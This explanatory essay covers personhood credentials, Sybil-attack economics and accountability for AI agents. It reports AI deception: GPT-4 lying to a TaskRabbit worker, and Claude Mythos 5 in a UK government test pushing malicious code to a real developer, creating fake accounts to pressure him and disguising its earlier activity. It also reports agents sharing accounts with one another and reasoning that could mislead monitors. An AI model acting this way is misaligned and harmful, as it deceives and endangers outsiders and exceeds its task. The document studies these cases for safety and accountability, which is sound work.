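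In a simple version, the issuer keeps a public list with one key for each person it has enrolled. Each person holds the matching secret key k. To join a service called s, the person computes a nullifier

n = H(k, s),

where H is a hash function. The person also gives a zero-knowledge proof that n comes from a secret key that matches some key on the list. The service stores n. If the same person tries to join again, the service will see the same n, but another service will see an unrelated number.

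The formula contains no time window, so a ban on n lasts as long as the person keeps the same secret key. But the person loses some privacy, because a service can link everything they do there under one pseudonym. PACT would make even two visits to the same site unlinkable.

Bans can still fail when people replace their credentials. If someone loses a phone and gets a new secret key, they will have a new pseudonym on every service, so a banned operator could return by claiming to have lost a phone. Adler and colleagues point out that the limit of one credential per person becomes harder to enforce if replacement is too easy. An issuer could revoke the old credential each time it issues a new one, but it would then have to store some information linking people to their credentials.

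A person could also use the credential to vouch for an AI agent. The agent would show the shop that a real person stands behind it, and if it kept cancelling orders, the shop could suspend that person's pseudonym and turn away all their other agents. Adler and colleagues also describe a buyer on an auction site who creates several personas and has them make very low offers, so the seller will think an item is worth less than it is. If all the personas had to show the same pseudonym, the site would know they belonged to one person.

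But the shop can't tell from the pseudonym whom to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that legal liability usually requires a person the victim can identify, and that a personhood credential alone doesn't identify its holder.

### How an issuer can tell people apart

All of this depends on the issuer noticing when someone applies twice. One way to do that is to check government documents. Many passports contain a chip with government-signed data, so an applicant can't pass the check with an AI-generated picture of a passport. The issuer can record which passport numbers people have used without recording which credential each person received. British Columbia's government already issues a similar credential.

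Another way is to measure people's bodies. The largest such system, World ID, comes from Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its Orb device scans a person's iris and creates a credential based on the iris's unique properties, according to Fortune (2025). The company says it stores no biometric data and that the verification information stays on the person's phone.

World ID had reached about 17.9 million people by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population. Many app users haven't had a scan. Biometric Update reported early in 2026 that the app had nearly 40 million users and that World had verified just over 17 million people.

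Companies that use World ID choose which level of verification to require. A site that accepts unverified accounts gets little protection against people who open several. Tinder is using World ID to show that a real person is behind a profile, and Zoom plans to use it against deepfakes in video calls. In March, World introduced AgentKit, which lets agents act on behalf of verified people, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*.

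An issuer could also rely on applicants' friends to vouch for them. But Adler and colleagues note that someone who belongs to several separate social circles might get a credential through each.

### What 10,000 identities would cost

An attacker who can't create identities can still rent them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets people use their credentials without limits. People would verify accounts with their own credentials and then hand the accounts to bots, much as CAPTCHA workers sell their answers. There is already a trade in photographs of people holding up their passports, which buyers use to pass identity checks.

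Suppose a site accepts three issuers, so each person can have three identities. An attacker who wants 10,000 identities needs the help of 3,334 people (10,000/3, rounded up). In general, N identities at m per person cost ⌈N/m⌉ · p, where p is the rent for one person's credentials. The rents in the table are hypothetical.

| Identities per person | People needed | Cost at $2 per person | Cost at $20 per person |
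|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | 3,334 | $6,668 | $66,680 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

At the 2010 price of $8 per thousand, 10,000 Gmail accounts cost $80. If each person had three identities and rented out all three for $20, an attacker would pay more than 800 times as much for 10,000 identities. Even the cheapest case in the table costs 25 times as much.

The comparison makes the credentials look stronger than they are, because a Gmail account is an account with one company, while a personhood credential works everywhere. Together, the 3,334 people could open 10,000 accounts on each of 50 sites, giving the attacker 500,000 accounts at about 13 cents each. If the rent were $2, each account would cost 1.3 cents, which isn't much more than the 0.8 cents a Gmail account cost.

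Adler and colleagues argue that people will be reluctant to sell their only credential from an issuer, which should keep prices high. But privacy protections reduce the owner's risk. If a shop bans a rented pseudonym, other sites won't know, so an owner who never uses that shop loses nothing. A Moderator shared by many sites, as PACT allows, would make renting riskier, because abuse on one site would reduce access to all of them. Issuers could also require people to scan their iris or passport again every few months, so an attacker would have to keep paying the owners.

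An operator that wants to get around one ban pays much less. If the shop accepts identities from three issuers, the operator can come back twice with its own remaining identities. After that, it can rent someone else's for $20.

### People who can't or don't want to enroll

Any site that requires a credential will shut some people out. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. They suggest that several kinds of issuer could cover more people, and that services could make credentials optional for basic access.

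PACT would let a visitor without an Endorsement solve a CAPTCHA or create an account instead. This keeps the web open, but attackers can do the same. Many agents can now solve CAPTCHAs, and human solvers charge very little, so a site that gives these visitors a full allowance effectively has no limit. If it gives them a smaller allowance, people without a subscription or phone number will get worse service.

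Others may enroll under pressure. World has offered cryptocurrency for iris scans, an approach that Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks* describes as not particularly gentle. Someone who badly needs the money may find the offer hard to refuse. Fortune reported investigations of the company in Germany and Argentina and bans in Spain and Hong Kong. Credentials based on documents would let people avoid the scan, but only if the sites they use accept those credentials.

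An abusive employer or partner could also force someone to hand over a credential. Expiry dates and regular checks limit how long a stolen credential works, but they help less when the abuser can force the owner to attend the check.

### The power of issuers

Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and that an issuer could secretly create extra credentials for its own use. They recommend audits and, above all, several competing issuers, so that nobody depends on a single issuer.

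Accepting more issuers also lets each person get more identities. A site can partly avoid this by choosing issuers that serve different people. If two states give credentials only to their own residents, accepting both adds many people but few duplicates. This doesn't work for issuers that anyone can join, such as World ID.

Issuers may also gain power if sites start to demand more than proof of personhood. Cloudflare admits that a system built to prove one property can prove others. A site that now asks for proof of a solved CAPTCHA could later ask for proof of an Apple or Google account, or of an approved device. In 2023, Google abandoned a proposal that would have let sites check a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Mozilla argues that if sites had used it to admit only approved browsers, launching a new one would have been virtually impossible.

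Cloudflare replies that sites already make such demands through fingerprinting and forced logins, and that users can at least see what an explicit proof reveals. It also suggests a test. Anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still get access to the web, and developers should stop work on any method that makes this impossible. So far the test is only a promise, though browser makers could enforce part of it by refusing to work with Anchors that too few people use, as Schlesinger and colleagues suggest for privacy reasons. This would also give browser makers more power.

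### A person behind the agent

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but that person may not be present when it is used. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, a site can't tell from the Credential alone whether the user or the user's agent is presenting it. The architecture draft therefore doesn't support Cloudflare's claim, made in its announcement, that PACT would let a browser "prove that a human is in the loop."

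This hardly matters to the shop, which wants to limit cancelled orders no matter who places them. It matters more for actions that a person should approve, such as a large payment. World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to verify that a real person approved certain actions by an AI system. The check has to happen at the time of the action, and the person could still approve it without reading the request.

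A personhood credential doesn't show whether the person who verified an account is the one using it. This matters most on sites whose users want to meet people. A member of a dating site could verify an account with a credential and then let an agent write all the messages. Adler and colleagues concede that a service that wants to forbid this will still have to look for signs of AI in its members' behavior, such as being online at all hours.

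## What changes when the agent itself can choose to hide?

In most of the cases so far, a person decided that a program should hide. A spammer wrote software to open fake accounts, or an operator left out a user-agent string that a site could have blocked. An AI agent can also plan to hide on its own, when hiding looks like a way to reach a goal someone gave it. Saying that the agent "chooses" to hide needn't imply anything about its inner life. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that people would call planning if a person had produced it, and "choose" can be used the same way.

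An early example dates from 2023, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA by hiring a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

The testers staged much of this. A researcher operated the browser for the model, suggested TaskRabbit and asked the model to write out its reasoning. But the model came up with the lie itself, writing that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

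### Fake accounts in a government test

In July 2026, a far more capable model deceived people with much less help. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could hack into small simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

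In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and turned to an open-source project on GitHub whose developers had no connection to the test. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code, then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

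The agent had tried a Sybil attack and considered whitewashing, though nobody had asked it to do either. Another agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts.

The conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, so the incident is weak evidence about how often ordinary agents would do this.

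### Replays of the incident

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment." A more charitable explanation is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, since it called the people it was attacking "personas." *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for UK AISI.

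Agents on long tasks regularly condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would do harm.

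With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people.

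A site therefore can't learn much by asking an agent whether it is following the rules. Reading the agent's reasoning may not help either. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project had an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in a similar incident in Anthropic's own tests, such reasoning would probably have kept the company's monitor from flagging the model.

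The team then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that target. This was the last of five stages, and creating a fake identity was an earlier one.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
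| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted the attack would fail, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller or it were more capable.

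Some of those obstacles were ordinary sign-up checks. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 gave up on opening a GitHub account because it couldn't get an email address or pass the CAPTCHA. In the real incident, however, it got past GitHub's checks. Such checks may stop an agent in some runs, but if it runs many times and leaves the account for others to use, it needs to succeed only once.

### Why newer models scored lower

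Anthropic's own replays also showed that newer Claude models started the attack far less often than Mythos 5, Constantin reports. The newer models may be more honest, or they may be better at noticing tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its score is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

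UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The models that attacked less also suspected a test more, so the data aren't enough to settle the question.

Awareness of a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model created fake identities, among other things, and attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. But in 89 percent of runs across the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have been more willing to attack because it thought nobody could get hurt. Its actions still exceeded the limits of its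 task, and the Mythos 5 case shows that an agent can be wrong about who is real.

### Who holds the keys

What an agent controls determines how well an identity scheme can withstand its attempts to hide. There are four situations, which differ in who holds the signing keys and who can be held accountable for the agent.

| Situation | Who holds the keys | Who could be held to account |
|---|---|---|
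| A provider hosts the agent and signs its traffic | The provider | The provider and, through its records, the user |
| The agent runs on a user's own computer | The user's software, or the provider if it signs on its servers | The user, and possibly the provider |
| Someone runs a model with downloadable weights | That person | That person, if anyone can find them |
| The agent acts against its operator's wishes | The operator holds the official key, but the agent holds the passwords to accounts it opened | The operator, though it didn't intend the act |

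A hosted agent doesn't need access to its own signing key. The provider can keep the key on a separate server that signs every outgoing request, so the agent can't omit the signature unless it finds another route to the internet. In UK AISI's test, the agent had such a route and sent some of its traffic through an anonymity network, which set off the institute's alarm.

Even if the agent had signed everything, the signatures would have reached only GitHub. GitHub could have noticed that several new accounts came from the same operator, but the maintainer saw only comments from what looked like several programmers. To protect people like the maintainer, a platform would have to act on the signatures itself or show its users which accounts belong together.

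A provider's records can help trace an act afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, until August, when it was collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A victim couldn't have done this, so accountability for a hosted agent depends on the provider's willingness to search its records.

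**An agent on a user's own computer** can use whatever the user is logged in to, and websites will attribute its actions to the user, as the Ninth Circuit did with Comet. But the user may not know what the agent did. The provider may have a record if the model runs on its servers, as Comet's assistant partly does. An agent can also avoid signing more easily here than on a provider's servers, because if it controls the whole computer, it could start a second browser that doesn't sign.

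**A self-hosted agent** leaves no transcripts with a provider, and no provider can shut it down. Whoever runs it can remove any software that makes it sign its requests, or train the model further until it no longer refuses to lie. A website can then rely only on what it requires before granting access, such as a deposit or a personhood credential. The person who runs the agent is responsible for it, but a victim may be unable to identify them.

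**An agent can act against its operator's wishes** in any of these settings. The operator can withdraw the official key but may not know about accounts the agent opened on its own. UK AISI had to read through the transcripts and work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind. It is also unclear who should pay if such an agent does damage. The Record reported that this incident and similar ones had raised questions about liability.

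Threatening such an agent with a ban may not deter it. In the simplified game described earlier, a cheater lost nine times as much from a permanent ban as it gained by cheating, because it cared almost as much about the next round as about the current one. But an agent that pursues only its current task doesn't care what happens afterward, so it loses nothing from a ban. The threat can still give the operator a reason to restrain the agent, but only if the operator foresees the problem. UK AISI, for example, did not expect its agents to target real people.

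### Limits that the agent can't waive

An operator can restrict an agent in advance by giving it keys with narrow powers. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes permission as a rule P(a, t, s) that returns "allow" or "deny" for an agent a, a transaction t and the current state s of the blockchain. Because the rule depends on the state, it can make a key expire, or stop working once the agent has spent a set amount. A shopping agent whose key allows $50 a day cannot raise that limit, whatever argument it invents.

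The rule has to run outside the model to have this effect. In a prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues (2025), agents that were supposed to verify each other's credentials sometimes agreed to skip authentication. Neither agent needed to forge a credential, because the agent responsible for checking it agreed not to. Ordinary software that refuses every connection without a valid credential would not skip the check.

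These limits cover only the keys the operator has issued. They don't apply to an account the agent opens elsewhere, so the operator also needs to control which sites the agent can reach. UK AISI has since started building finer network controls into its hacking tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

### What skill makes cheaper

Sufficiently capable agents may defeat identity schemes that depend on human effort, just as programs learned to solve CAPTCHAs, but they seem less likely to defeat other kinds.

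| Obstacle | What a more capable agent can do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Solve it | A small cost per attempt |
| Behavioral detection | Imitate people more closely | Signals that it doesn't know about |
| Waiting period or clean record | Keep many personas active at once | Time |
| Fee or deposit | Earn the money | Having to pay again for each identity |
| Vouching by real people | Persuade or pay them | How many people agree |
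| Personhood credential | Rent one, or trick its owner | How many people have one |
| Signature | Steal the key | The mathematics, if it can't |

The work of maintaining false personas used to be a real obstacle. If 50 personas each need ten minutes of posts and replies a day, one person needs more than eight hours a day to maintain them. An agent can do this in the background and remember what each persona has said. Stockpiled identities therefore take less human work to keep, and their records look more natural.

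Fees hold up better, but honest newcomers pay for that. Suppose an attacker gains G from each fake identity, which costs a fee p and labor worth ℓ. Creating one pays when

G > p + ℓ.

If G is $30, the fee is $10 and the labor costs $25, the attacker loses $5 per identity. If an agent cuts the labor to $1, the attacker makes $19. The site can stop this by raising the fee to $29, but every honest newcomer must also pay it. A more skilled agent may also earn more from each identity, for example by running more convincing scams. If G rises to $60, the fee has to be $59. Fees can still work against more skilled agents, but the fee needed can be more than many honest people would pay.

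Unlike CAPTCHAs, signatures don't depend on anything that people do better than machines. An AI system might find a way to forge them, but websites and operators could respond with longer keys or another type of signature.

A capable agent would more likely try to steal a key. All four incidents that Anthropic investigated involved unauthorized access to third-party systems, and such systems could contain signing keys. An operator can store its key in a hardware module that signs requests without revealing the key. An intruder could then use the module to sign requests during the break-in, but couldn't take the key.

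A limit per person is harder to defeat than a CAPTCHA because an agent can't create more people, however skilled it is. An agent that wants many identities still needs help from many people, but it doesn't need their informed consent. The TaskRabbit worker believed the story about poor eyesight, and The Record reports that the agent in UK AISI's test sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving something away) to real developers. An agent that can hold thousands of conversations at once could look for people who will rent out their credentials and others who can be tricked into handing them over. Persuasion would then lower the price of a credential without changing how many exist.

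### When is it still the same agent?

Bans and reputations assume that the agent behind a name stays the same. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness that turns the model's output into actions and a scaffold that provides extra tools such as memory. An operator can replace any of these and keep the same signing key. The formal definition in *Toward Web 4.0* lists an agent's identifier, keys, declared capabilities, a reference to its model and its degree of autonomy. Xia and colleagues add that the model may be opaque, in which case others might not notice when it changes.

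A different problem arises when an operator copies an agent together with its key, because all the copies add to one record and one bad copy can ruin it for the rest. Giving each copy its own key confines a bad record to that copy. The agents in UK AISI's test fitted neither pattern, because one agent used several accounts and several agents used accounts that another had opened. GitHub therefore could not have matched accounts to agents one to one.

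Retraining can make an old record misleading. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of the simulated challenges, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent. The newer model's awareness of tests may explain part of this gap, but a site that judged one version by the other's record could still be badly wrong. A record could also make an agent look safer than it is if a more harmful model replaced the original under the same key.

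A short calculation shows how much evidence is lost. If an agent has made n visits without misbehaving, and the visits are independent, a site can be 95 percent confident that the agent misbehaves on fewer than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

of its visits. After 1,000 clean visits, this limit is 0.3 percent. But the result applies only to the version that made the visits. Suppose a small shop gets 50 visits a month from an agent whose operator changes the model every month. The shop can never get the limit below 5.8 percent, however many years it deals with the agent. An agent that behaves well until a valuable opportunity comes along would make even that figure too optimistic.

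The shop could treat every new version as a newcomer, but operators would then have a reason to hide updates, since they would lose their good standing with each one. If the record carries over instead, an operator can earn a good reputation with a careful model and then switch to a reckless one.

Xia and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs and hardware attestations, in which a chip certifies the software it runs, as technical proof that could show which version is running. These could stop an operator from secretly changing models, but they don't show that a model will behave well. The survey notes that current proof systems can verify a simple rule-based bot against a specification, but not a language model with 13 billion parameters.

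What should count as the same agent also depends on why the shop is asking. To recover its losses from the cancelled orders, the shop needs to identify the customer or the operator, whichever model placed the orders. Who or what a ban should cover depends on the cause of the cancellations. If the customer told the agent to cancel, the ban should cover the customer, who could do the same with any other agent. If the model started cancelling on its own, the ban should cover that version of the model and end once the operator has fixed it. The shop sees the same cancelled orders in both cases. The operator may be able to tell the difference from its transcripts, but it has an interest in blaming the customer.
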